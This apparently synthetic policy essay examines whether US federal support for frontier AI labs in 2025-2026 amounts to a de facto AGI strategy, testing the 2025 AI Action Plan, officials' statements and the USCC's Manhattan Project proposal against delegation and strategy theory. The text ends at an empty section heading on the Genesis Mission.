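# Whether federal backing of private frontier labs amounts to a de facto US AGI strategy

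## The question, the two readings and five tests

Between January 2025 and December 2026, the United States government helped the country's leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies by speeding up permits for data centers, offering federal land and access to power, removing rules, challenging state AI laws and signing defense contracts. Several of the companies say they intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. The government seldom stated this goal, at least before an order of September 29, 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the official federal name for all AI, regardless of its capability.

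Does this help amount to a de facto AGI strategy, meaning a consistent pattern of actions that serves the goal of building AGI, whether or not anyone has declared that goal? The alternative is that officials want economic growth, military tools and a lead over China, and would back the same companies even if their founders had never mentioned AGI. The question is hard because the permits and contracts could look much the same either way. The answer also affects who is responsible. If the government is pursuing AGI through private firms, it has made a choice that Congress and voters can ask it to defend. If not, nobody in public office has decided whether the country should build AGI, and the companies are deciding by themselves.

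### What the labs say they are building

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Apart from skilled staff, they most need compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialized chips. The chips sit in data centers, and large data centers need land, permits and a great deal of electricity, so a government can help or hinder a lab in many ways. Federal backing here means any federal action that lowers a lab's costs or removes a legal obstacle, or any federal purchase of its product.

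The companies do not agree on what AGI is. According to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025), the physicist Mark Gubrud was among the first to use the term. In 1997 he described systems that rival the human brain and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. A few years later, the researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss took it to mean a system that could learn any cognitive task a competent person can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while its general company page describes AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

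These are different targets, and the difference matters for judging a government. On the charter's definition AGI is a fact about the labor market, and an official who wants AI to take over most paid work in the name of growth already wants something very close to AGI, under another name. "Generally smarter than humans" is vaguer and probably harder to reach, and a growth-minded official could do without it. Superintelligence is more demanding again: AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. (The capitalized federal term "Super Intelligence" does not mean this.)

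"AGI-seeking firm" is a loose category, because only OpenAI, of the five firms discussed here, names AGI as the goal in its current mission statement. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and its charter commits the company to try to build AGI directly. Google DeepMind's mission, as given in *Finding humour in AI*, is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", although elsewhere the company writes of the transformation that AI, "and ultimately artificial general intelligence", could bring. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Goldman notes that Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with a mission to build AGI. When xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Musk described their joint mission as "scaling to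 make a sentient sun to understand the Universe". Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published in July 2025, promises "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone".

Some leaders have also backed away from the term AGI. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI", but by that summer he was calling it "not a super-useful term". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had never liked the term and preferred "powerful AI". Goldman links the retreat partly to OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed people who had expected a breakthrough when it was released in August 2025. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said companies had stopped saying AGI in public because this makes it easier to avoid regulation while they go on building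 it.

Whatever the motive for dropping the vocabulary, Meta at least seems to have kept the ambition. In a July 2026 op-ed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), Zuckerberg treated the arrival of superintelligence as settled and asked only who would have access to it. Two weeks later he published an essay on the same theme that also urged the United States and its allies to build energy capacity and infrastructure faster, according to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). The essay thus combined the ambition with a request for help. But Zuckerberg argued for the help by saying that America must stay ahead of rivals such as China, and an official with no interest in superintelligence could accept that argument.

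### When a pattern of acts is a strategy

American officers learn that a strategy joins ends (what one wants), ways (how one plans to get it) and means (the resources one will use). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Strategy* (2019), a note on military doctrine, adds risk as a fourth element and warns that the formula alone is not enough to turn ideas into action. The formula goes back to Arthur Lykke, who taught at the US Army War College in the 1980s. Webb (2019), in *Rethinking Strategy*, argues that it succeeded less because it was sound than because of the circumstances of that decade and Lykke's control of the college's main strategy textbook. Webb prefers to see strategy as a continuing exchange in which the results of operations feed back into the plan.

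The formula is useful for federal AI policy mostly because it separates the end, which people disagree about, from the means and the way, which are visible. The means are land, electricity and contracts, and the way is to remove obstacles for private companies. In the military tradition, leaders first settle on a policy and strategy then serves it, so a strategy can hardly be accidental, though it may well be secret.

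Management scholars have been more permissive. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, placed real strategies on a continuum from deliberate ones, which leaders intend and then carry out, to emergent ones, which take shape in what an organization does although nobody intended the whole. They found several types in between, two of which could describe Washington. In an "umbrella" strategy, leaders set broad bounds and leave others to work out the content, as a president would by telling the labs only to win and letting them decide what winning meant. In an "unconnected" strategy, one part of an organization follows its own pattern, with or without the center's approval, as a single office would if it quietly favored AGI while the rest of the government focused on jobs.

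If every pattern counts as a strategy, so does every side effect of policy. A city that salts its roads each winter brings steady work to rust-repair shops, but supporting those shops is not its strategy. A de facto AGI strategy therefore requires more than consistency. The aim of achieving AGI must explain the government's actions better than rival aims do, especially where the government had to give something up.

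### Delegation

A government that wanted AGI without building it itself would be delegating. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, applies political science's standard account of delegation to public research. In this account, a principal needs a task done but cannot do it directly, so it hands the task to an agent. The agent usually knows far more about the work, which causes two problems. The principal has trouble telling which candidate is competent and shares its goal (adverse selection), and once chosen, the agent has an incentive to shirk, cheat or follow its own interests at the principal's expense (moral hazard).

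Principals respond by monitoring the agent or by giving it a stake in success. For example, fire insurers send investigators to find the cause of a fire, and the government lets federally funded inventors share in the royalties from their inventions. Outsiders can look for evidence of such arrangements, including reporting duties, inspections or rights over the product. Contracts can also mention AGI explicitly. Under OpenAI's private agreement with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, Microsoft's access to later technology would be restricted if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Goldman reports that this clause was still in force in August 2025, though Microsoft was pushing to remove it.

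A lack of such traces probably would not prove that no delegation took place. On Guston's account, American politicians and scientists tacitly agreed after the Second World War that an independent scientific community would automatically produce honest and useful work, and close supervision came only after that agreement began to break down in the late 1970s. Braun (2003), in *Lasting tensions in research policy-making*, calls the earlier practice "blind delegation". A government could delegate AGI in the same way. The labs' own motives would not rule out delegation either, since agents in this theory normally act out of self-interest. But the theory does require a principal who wants the task done.

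Guston notes that governments usually turn to research agents for things that markets undersupply, but investors were already paying for AGI on a vast scale. A government that wanted AGI might therefore have little to buy and mainly obstacles to remove, which would make delegation hard to distinguish from ordinary deregulation. Guston also points out that "Washington" is shorthand for a chain of principals and agents, in which voters delegate to Congress, Congress to the agencies, and the agencies to contractors. The people inside any one of these bodies may want different things.

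### Delegated pursuit, indifference and a position between them

On the first reading, delegated pursuit, the US government wants AGI and leaves private labs to build it. Defenders of this reading can argue that most of the researchers, chips and practical knowledge are in a handful of companies, and a federal project would have to hire them away or take them over. The companies have already said they aim to build AGI. The easiest policy for a government that wants to reach AGI first is to help them and say little, because a declared AGI program could frighten voters, push China to move faster and make officials answerable for whatever the labs produce. If this reading is right, we should therefore expect officials to stay silent about pursuing AGI.

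That last step is also the reading's weakest point. If silence and a declaration would both count as evidence for an AGI strategy, the claim can never be proven wrong. To be worth holding, it has to predict something else, for example that officials will accept real losses elsewhere to keep AGI on schedule.

Under the indifference reading, Washington supports the labs for other reasons and has no view on whether they reach AGI. This reading requires fewer assumptions. Governments have long courted industries that promise investment, weapons and an edge over a rival, without adopting the philosophy of every supplier. The labs already sell products that offices and armed forces can use. Their missions also range from giving everyone a personal assistant to understanding the universe, and no single policy could sensibly pursue them all. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI,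 called AGI "overhyped" in 2025, according to Goldman. It would be odd for a government to organize its policy around a goal that its own AI adviser thought overhyped, but Sacks was one official among many, and someone can doubt that AGI is near and still want it.

A third reading falls between these two, with Washington wanting "dominance" in AI as a whole and taking AGI if it comes. On this reading the labs matter, but so do chip exports and adoption, meaning the spread of existing AI through the economy, the government and the armed forces. Because dominance is relative, a government that seeks it could be content with slower progress at home so long as China slowed down more, whereas a government that wanted AGI for its own sake would count any delay as a loss. A government seeking dominance might also prefer a world that runs on American models and chips to a faster breakthrough in one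 American laboratory.

### The five tests

Five questions, put to each federal measure in turn, help to tell these readings apart.

1. Stated aim: does the measure name AGI, or describe it in other words?
2. Selection: does it favor AGI-seeking firms over other AI companies or other builders of data centers?
3. Substitution: would it make equal sense if AGI were impossible?
4. Control: does the government steer the work or hold a claim on the result?
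5. Priority: does AGI win when it conflicts with other aims?

An imaginary law, the Airfield Act, offers a permit decision within 90 days and a cheap lease to any company that builds a data center of at least one gigawatt (roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) on a disused military airfield. The preamble mentions jobs and American leadership in AI. A frontier lab, a video-streaming service and a company that rents out servers all apply.

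The Act's stated aim does not support the delegated pursuit reading. This is weak evidence, because the labs themselves have freely changed their vocabulary and officials might have many reasons not to mention AGI. A preamble about "systems that outperform human experts at most work" would count as naming AGI, since it describes AGI. The result of the selection test is less clear than the Act's text suggests. All three applicants compete on equal terms, but if hardly anyone except a frontier lab needs a gigawatt on one site, the threshold favors the labs in practice. The list of winners would then be better evidence than the statute.

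The Act would make sense even if AGI were impossible, because the sites would still house ordinary AI services and employ electricians. The same will be true of most measures that help data centers, so this is only moderate evidence against an AGI strategy. It shows that AGI isn't needed to explain the law, but the drafters may still have had AGI in mind. The government collects rent from its tenants, but it has no say over what they train and owns no part of the resulting models. This fits indifference to AGI best, though a government that had blindly delegated the pursuit of AGI could act the same way. Even if the government had taken control, that alone wouldn't show it was pursuing AGI, because officials may supervise a lab in order to hold it back.

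Suppose Congress amends the Act so that only companies with a credible plan for AI that can do most expert work may apply. They would have to report their progress every year, and the government would get first use of the finished system. The first four answers would all change, and jobs and leadership would no longer explain the law very well.

Priority can be tested only when goals conflict, and neither version of the statute contains such a conflict. Suppose a heat wave leaves the regional grid short of power, and the agency in charge must cut off either the lab, halfway through training its most advanced model, or a nearby factory that makes artillery shells. If it shuts the factory to protect the training run, that is strong evidence for delegated pursuit, even under the original Act, which never mentions AGI. If it shuts down the lab, military supply came first, and the amended Act's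 language about expert-level AI seems much less serious.

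## The 2025 AI Action Plan and what officials said about AGI

The Trump administration published its fullest statement of AI policy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", on July 23, 2025. Trump had ordered the plan in his first week back in office. R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes the order as seeking to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The plan is the natural place to apply the stated-aim test because it gives instructions to most of the government and explains why.

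Three senior officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who spent about four months as a more junior official in Kratsios's office, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that he "held the pen" for most of the process. Agencies commented on the drafts, and when two agencies wanted opposite things, the person drafting the plan decided.

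The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, open models, workers, science and the use of AI in business and government. The second covers data centers, electricity, chip factories and the people to build them. The third, on diplomacy and security, combines exports of American AI to allies with tighter controls on what reaches rivals.

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The ecosystem includes semiconductors, models and applications, and the plan's aim is for allies to build on the American versions of all three. The signatories compare this competition to the space race. But the space race had a visible finish line, a person on the Moon,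 and the plan never describes an equivalent for AI. A country could have the largest ecosystem with the second-best model if enough of the world used its chips and software.

### What the text contains

The terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the plan. "Frontier" appears 12 times in the body, once in a passage about new energy sources. Most of the other 11 uses concern the government buying, testing or understanding frontier models, or watching those in other countries. Only one is about advancing the frontier, and it calls for "strategic, targeted investment in the most promising paths".

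That sentence comes from a short passage on the science of AI, which is probably as close as the plan comes to AGI. The passage says that future breakthroughs may transform what AI can do, as large language models did, and that America must remain the leading pioneer of them. Its one recommendation is to prioritize research into "new and transformative paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI". The plan also says that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". A government pursuing AGI could have written both sentences, but so could one that only wanted to stay ahead of China, however capable the technology became.

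The plan also promises that AI will improve American lives by complementing people's work, "not replacing it". This may only be reassurance, since the plan also asks the Labor Department to fund retraining for people who lose jobs to AI. Even so, the promise is hard to reconcile with AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Pethokoukis (2025), in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, approved of most of the plan but found it "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence, and worried that this left the country exposed to machines that could outthink their makers. A commentary in Insurance Journal, *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), made a similar complaint. The idea was certainly available to the drafters. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think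 tank that Ball joined after leaving government, had offered three considerations in favor of a plan: competition with China, barriers to adoption, and the unique nature of AGI. The published plan covers the first two at length but does not address AGI.

### Frontier development or adoption

The plan's recommendations may be a better guide than its introduction. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, a detailed reading of the plan, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the proposals "far superior to the rhetoric". The sample below covers all three pillars and sorts each proposal by whether it would mainly help companies build more capable AI, help people use AI, or do both.

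| Recommendation | Mainly serves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fund research into new paradigms for AI | Frontier development | It aims directly at greater capability |
| Gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Frontier development | It shows how close rivals are |
| Fund research on interpreting and controlling models | Both | Developers need it, but the plan justifies it by military use |
| Speed up permits and offer federal land for data centers | Both | Data centers train models and also run them |
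| Revise federal rules that hinder AI | Both | The plan names development and deployment together |
| Develop a financial market for compute | Both | Startups and academics could rent chips without long contracts |
| Set up regulatory "sandboxes" where firms can try out AI tools | Adoption | The tools already exist |
| Give federal staff access to frontier language models | Adoption | The government is a customer |
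| Automate military workflows | Adoption | It changes how the armed forces work |
| Export packages of American chips, models and applications | Adoption | It spreads existing products abroad |
| Offer tax-free training in AI skills | Adoption | It prepares workers to use AI |

Some proposals fit none of these headings, such as testing whether frontier models could help with weapons, which Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, singled out for praise. Counting rows would also be misleading, because a single data-center measure could matter more to a lab than all the adoption measures together. But few recommendations aim at capability alone. The plan gives adoption so much room because, it says, the bottleneck to AI's full potential is "not necessarily the availability of models" but slow adoption, particularly in large, established organizations. A government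 trying to reach AGI would more likely have looked for the bottleneck in research, chips or power. The plan addresses all three, but its official web summary, also called *America's AI Action Plan*, says that it is ultimately "the uses of technology" that create growth, jobs and scientific advances.

On the selection test, the plan does little to single out firms pursuing AGI. It recommends giving startups and academics access to compute and creating a supportive environment for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its one condition specific to frontier developers is a burden, because federal agencies may buy only from those whose language models are free of "top-down ideological bias". Most of the recommendations would also make sense if AGI were impossible.

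One of the plan's military proposals is a surprising result on the control test. It calls for agreements with cloud companies that would give the Defense Department "priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". This is a claim on the labs' most important input, though not on anything they build with it. It also bears on priority, because in a war the military's needs would come before a company's training run. The clause shows that officials thought about taking compute away from private companies and gave armed conflict as the reason. It doesn't show that they would put AGI second, since the department would presumably use the chips to run AI of its own choosing.

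### One year of implementation

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) used public evidence as of August 27, 2026 to check whether agencies had acted on each of the plan's 103 recommendations.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

A recommendation counts as "completed" once an agency has released the public document or program it called for. The auditors found plenty of guidance, task forces, solicitations and requests for information, but much less evidence of trained workers, finished infrastructure or signed export deals. For example, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its export program but had not publicly named any winning packages, and the federal market for compute did not exist.

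Ball gave a higher estimate two months earlier in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview recorded as he prepared to join the company. He thought someone with a security clearance would find the list 30% to 40% done. He said officials had carried out some of the military and intelligence items in secret, so a few of the 33 unverifiable recommendations may be finished. Secret work on frontier AI is therefore possible, but his account is not evidence that it exists. The progress the Wilson Center could see included procurement agreements, automated science labs, model evaluations and compute for more than 600 academic research teams. The center described no program dedicated to building AGI.

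### What officials said they believed

At least one senior Biden adviser expected AGI soon. Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, reports that Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, thought transformative AI was likely to arrive before the end of the decade and was urging journalists and policymakers to take the possibility seriously. Buchanan made the case in March 2025, after leaving office, in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". In October 2024, while Buchanan was still in office, Biden had issued a national security memorandum directing agencies to keep the country ahead in advanced AI, use it in defense and intelligence, and have the most capable models tested for dangers.

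The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that both the Biden and Trump governments acted as "chief enabler" of American firms in a race to AGI. It cites the Klein interview and Trump's January 2025 order. The interview is good evidence that an important adviser expected AGI, and the order is good evidence that Trump wanted dominance. Neither shows that either government wanted AGI, since a government can expect AGI and plan for it without wanting it.

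Under Trump, the most prominent statements instead downplayed AGI. On August 9, 2025, less than three weeks after signing the Action Plan, Sacks argued in a long post on X that events had refuted the "Doomer narratives". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a blog post by an economist who agreed with him, reproduces the full text. Sacks disputed the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves its competitors behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He argued that if this were happening, the gap between the best model and the rest should be growing. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He added that models could not set their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their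 output. He concluded that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

Sacks's argument is good evidence that no company had begun a runaway take-off by the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether AGI was coming. Five labs could approach AGI within a few months of one another, and their scores would still cluster as he described. He also qualified his claim, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

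Sacks's preferences are more revealing than his predictions. He called the situation "Goldilocks" and a possible best case, because five strong American companies were competing and no single entity held all the power. He most feared a merger of corporate and state power. An official secretly counting on a lab to reach AGI first would have had mixed feelings at best about signs that no lab was pulling away. Sacks welcomed those signs, which is consistent with wanting the United States to dominate AI without any one company dominating the industry.

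Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further around the same time. Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, quotes him as calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful" and "effectively proven wrong". His apparent evidence was the disappointing release of GPT-5 that month. Zvi replied that the claim depended on what "imminent" meant. Krishnan's view was reasonable if it meant within six months or perhaps a year. But if it meant years rather than decades, which is the sense that matters for policy, a single model that fit the existing trend did not disprove it. Another critic quoted by Zvi noted that OpenAI had a stronger, unreleased reasoning model that had performed at gold-medal level in the international mathematics and programming olympiads. If OpenAI had waited a few months and called that model GPT-5, the same technical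 progress might have left the opposite impression.

Zvi seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. But he thought officials were using the dismissal to make policy as if AGI were decades away. If he was right, they could hardly have been organizing policy around its arrival, which would count against the idea of a de facto AGI strategy.

Other senior officials talked mostly about American leadership in AI and how people would use it. According to the Wilson Center, Kratsios told a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in 2025 that the real AI revolution would come from what people did with frontier systems. In January 2026 he told a House committee that the plan had three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing "energy dominance" and exporting American technology. In the White House (2025) announcement of the plan, Rubio spoke of making sure that the world "continues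 to run on American technology". In a February 2025 speech in Paris, which the plan quotes, Vice President JD Vance warned that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

Trump made the broadest promise when he launched the plan, saying the United States would do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" (quoted by Pethokoukis). Taken literally, this would settle the priority test in favor of AI leadership rather than AGI. Leadership would require AGI only if a rival were about to build it.

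### The drafter's account

Ball, however, did take the prospect seriously. He considers it very likely that some form of superintelligence will arrive within 20 years, according to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (Wiblin, 2025), the summary of an interview from that autumn. On the day the plan came out, he introduced it in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, by asking what the government should do today so that America "succeeds with advanced AI in the future".

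In the June 2026 interview he said he had written the plan both for Washington in 2025 and for the same people a little later, when they would be "30% more AGI pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is near, and then 50%. He hoped they would reread it and understand it differently. Later he cited the emergency-compute clause as an example of something officials might carry out in secret. He linked it to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting that the government would take charge of AGI development, and said the plan put the idea in language mundane enough that few readers noticed. He thought the plan should have been more explicit that it was about "generalist agents that can do all kinds of stuff".

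This is the best evidence that the plan's silence hid something, and Ball was in a position to know. But he was speaking 11 months later, after AI had advanced a good deal and as he was about to join a lab, and people often credit their old work with more foresight than it had. He also said that AI was happening, that the government was "not leading it", and that officials needed to work out how to take advantage of it for the sake of American power. That does not fit well with the government pursuing AGI. He regretted leaving out detailed case studies of how hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs could adopt AI, and he admitted that the plan read more like three dozen separate objectives than one document with a common strategy.

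One staff member's beliefs also cannot count as the government's. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an interview soon after he left, Ball said that a White House staffer's job is to achieve the president's objectives, and that people who privately substitute their own do not get far. If AGI was part of the plan's purpose, it was so only for Ball and perhaps a few colleagues. That resembles what Mintzberg and Waters called an "unconnected" strategy, in which one office follows a pattern that the center has not adopted. The signatories could agree to the emergency-compute clause as ordinary war preparation without sharing the scenario Ball had in mind.

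### How much silence proves

Officials who wanted AGI had reasons to avoid the term. By 2025 it was partly associated with people warning about AI, whom the administration regarded as opponents. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors, and Fortune (2026) reported that he later warned pessimism could make America lose the AI race. A plan that announced machines able to do most human work would have helped those critics. Ball mentioned the narrow range of acceptable opinion inside the administration as one reason the plan contained little about governing AI, and the same caution may have extended to AGI.

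The plan's format also made AGI less likely to come up. According to Ball, it listed steps that agencies could take within one to three years, using money and legal powers they already had. Someone who expected AGI in 2035 could have written such a list without mentioning it.

The plan's omission of the word "AGI" is therefore only weak evidence that the government isn't pursuing it. As a hypothetical example, a government pursuing AGI might leave the word out of such a plan 70% of the time, and one with no interest in AGI might leave it out 95% of the time. A reader who started at even odds should then lower the probability of pursuit from 50% to about 42% (0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95)).

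Open denial is stronger evidence than silence, since an official who wants to hide a goal can usually just not mention it. But Sacks and Krishnan had a motive to deny that AGI was near, whatever they believed, because the prospect of imminent AGI was one of the main arguments for the regulation they opposed. Their statements also came after the plan, so disappointment with GPT-5 cannot explain why the plan left AGI out.

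A government whose advisers call imminent AGI disproven could still be pursuing it, because officials can want a technology they don't expect soon. The Action Plan calls for embracing nuclear fusion, for example, which no power company yet sells. But governments tend to pursue distant technologies through long-term research funding, and the plan has only one recommendation of that kind for new AI paradigms. Its urgent measures concern permits, electricity and exports. If officials thought AGI was far off, that urgency must have had other sources, most obviously competition with China and the market for existing AI.

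Events in August 2025 offer a rough test of whether the administration backed the labs because of AGI. That month, two of its main AI advisers announced that the fast route to AGI had not appeared. If AGI had been the reason for the support, officials should have looked for another route or hurried less. The Wilson Center's record shows no such change. The science office began its review of burdensome regulations in September, a new order against state AI laws followed in December, and in January Kratsios was still describing the same priorities to Congress. Since support continued unchanged after officials stopped expecting AGI, it probably never depended on AGI. This is a judgment about 2025, however, and Ball had tried to write a plan that would still work if his readers changed their minds. An official who later came to want AGI could have kept nearly all of its recommendations and replaced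 only the introduction.

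## The proposed Manhattan Project for AGI and the Genesis Mission

Eight months before the Action Plan came out, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed an explicit AGI strategy to Congress. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security, and it receives a list of recommendations from the commission every year. An AGI program was the first of 32 recommendations in the report of November 19, 2024, according to MeriTalk.

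### The Commission's recommendation

In USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the proposal, the commissioners asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of that definition matches the usual meaning of AGI and the second half is close to superintelligence. A contractor would need to know which of the two the government was buying. (On the Commission's own web page of *Recommendations* the verb is "usurp", so perhaps nobody had gone over the central definition very carefully.)

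One of the two specific powers the commissioners proposed was broad, funded multiyear contracting authority for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies". Agencies can usually commit only the funds that Congress has already approved, often one year at a time, and a company that must build a data center before it can deliver anything would want a longer commitment.

The other power was a DX rating for items in the AI supply chain. DX is the higher of two priority levels that the Pentagon can attach to an order, and suppliers who cannot fill every order must fill DX orders first. They would then ship chips for the AGI program before chips for a bank or parts for most weapons. The legal authority for the rating comes from the Defense Production Act, which Pentagon officials threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026.

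The proposal is roughly what delegated pursuit would look like if officials were open about it. It names AGI, directs the money to the leading companies, and settles in advance who gets scarce chips. If AGI were impossible, the program would have no purpose, although some of the data centers would still be useful. The proposal is vague about control. The commissioners wrote of "acquiring" AGI but did not explain whether the government would own the system, license it, or just be the first customer. Tong noted in the Reuters report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that they stressed public-private partnerships without offering a specific investment strategy.

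The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and geopolitics, called the evidence for the proposal "threadbare". The chapter's key findings partly support this criticism. In them, the commissioners never mentioned AGI, ranked the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, and described China's record in AI as mixed. They cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and judged that China was unlikely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips by itself, at least with current technology. They also described heavy state investment and many Chinese efforts to build advanced models, but a country can build advanced models without racing to AGI.

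A defender of the proposal could point to the original Manhattan Project, which the United States began because it feared a German bomb, though Germany turned out to be far behind. If coming second would be irreversible, thin evidence about a rival might be enough to justify a crash program. But the same reasoning would apply to almost any decisive technology, and announcing a program could start the race that the commissioners thought was already under way.

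### Two other versions of a national project

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered somewhat better evidence. Its January 2025 memo for Trump's transition team, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, identified two Beijing research institutes that openly aimed to build AGI. It also noted that China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, twice the American figure of 4,439. However, private investment in AI in the United States was almost nine times China's in 2023.

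The think tank's plan was more detailed than the Commission's. It called for several parallel AGI "moonshots", reasoning that AGI is "not a pure hardware game" and that the country could therefore afford more than one. The first would be a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, where the Army could build quickly and agencies could easily access it. The president's AI czar would oversee it and a general would run it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program for COVID-19 vaccines. A steering committee modeled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940 would work for six months, and a national infrastructure bank would supply loans and equity. SCSP also wanted the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems.

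The memo gave no total cost and left "the nationalization issue" for others to clarify, but it noted that the United States had no explicitly named national AGI program. SCSP followed federal technology policy closely and wanted such a program, so its view is decent evidence that nobody in its circle regarded existing federal support as one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher whose scenario Ball had in mind, predicted a government AGI project rather than proposing one. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he forecast that AI would become so powerful that the government would have to step in, and that some form of the project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He imagined the labs and cloud companies working for the government in a joint venture, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, and did not expect outright nationalization. He argued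 that private labs could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a system with such military power belonged under a public chain of command.

The period in which he predicted a project has not ended, so the absence of one by December 2026 does not refute him. His argument does not support the delegated pursuit reading either. He expected the government to take charge because he thought leaving AGI to private labs would prove untenable, and he saw the years before that as a time when the government was not paying attention.

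### What became of the recommendation

The Commission can only advise, but its members kept promoting the idea. Two of them discussed it with Axios in February 2025 (*U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*). One of the two, Michael Kuiken, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that commissioners regularly talk with the executive branch, so the White House almost certainly knew of the proposal. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who had promoted it most visibly, joined the administration as an under secretary of state. His best-known initiative in that role concerned supply chains for chips and minerals.

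Congress did not create the program, and the Action Plan left it out. Lawmakers took a much smaller step in the defense authorization act of December 2025, which told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including technologies that could lead to AGI, and to propose policies for adopting and governing it. Asking a committee to study where the technology was heading suggests that the government had not already chosen to pursue AGI.

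USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) contains 28 items, and none of the public ones repeats the call for an AGI program. The commissioners instead asked for a "Quantum First" national goal of demonstrating a quantum computing advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science by 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with that proposal. On AI, the commissioners concentrated on chips, and suggested letting Chinese customers rent the most powerful ones through the cloud but not buy them. Recommendation 8 is in a classified annex on "advanced technology competition" and could include the AGI program, though nothing public indicates that it does.

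USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), published in March, repeats the old definition of AGI in a glossary, but its subject is how China spreads open models through its factories and collects industrial data there. It warns that even successful controls on computing power for training might not stop China from gaining an advantage through this adoption. The AI chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, covers China's attempt to control every layer of the technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report's 30 recommendations, mentions security reviews for Chinese open models in sensitive uses and a test for chip exports, but no AGI program.

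### What the Genesis Mission builds

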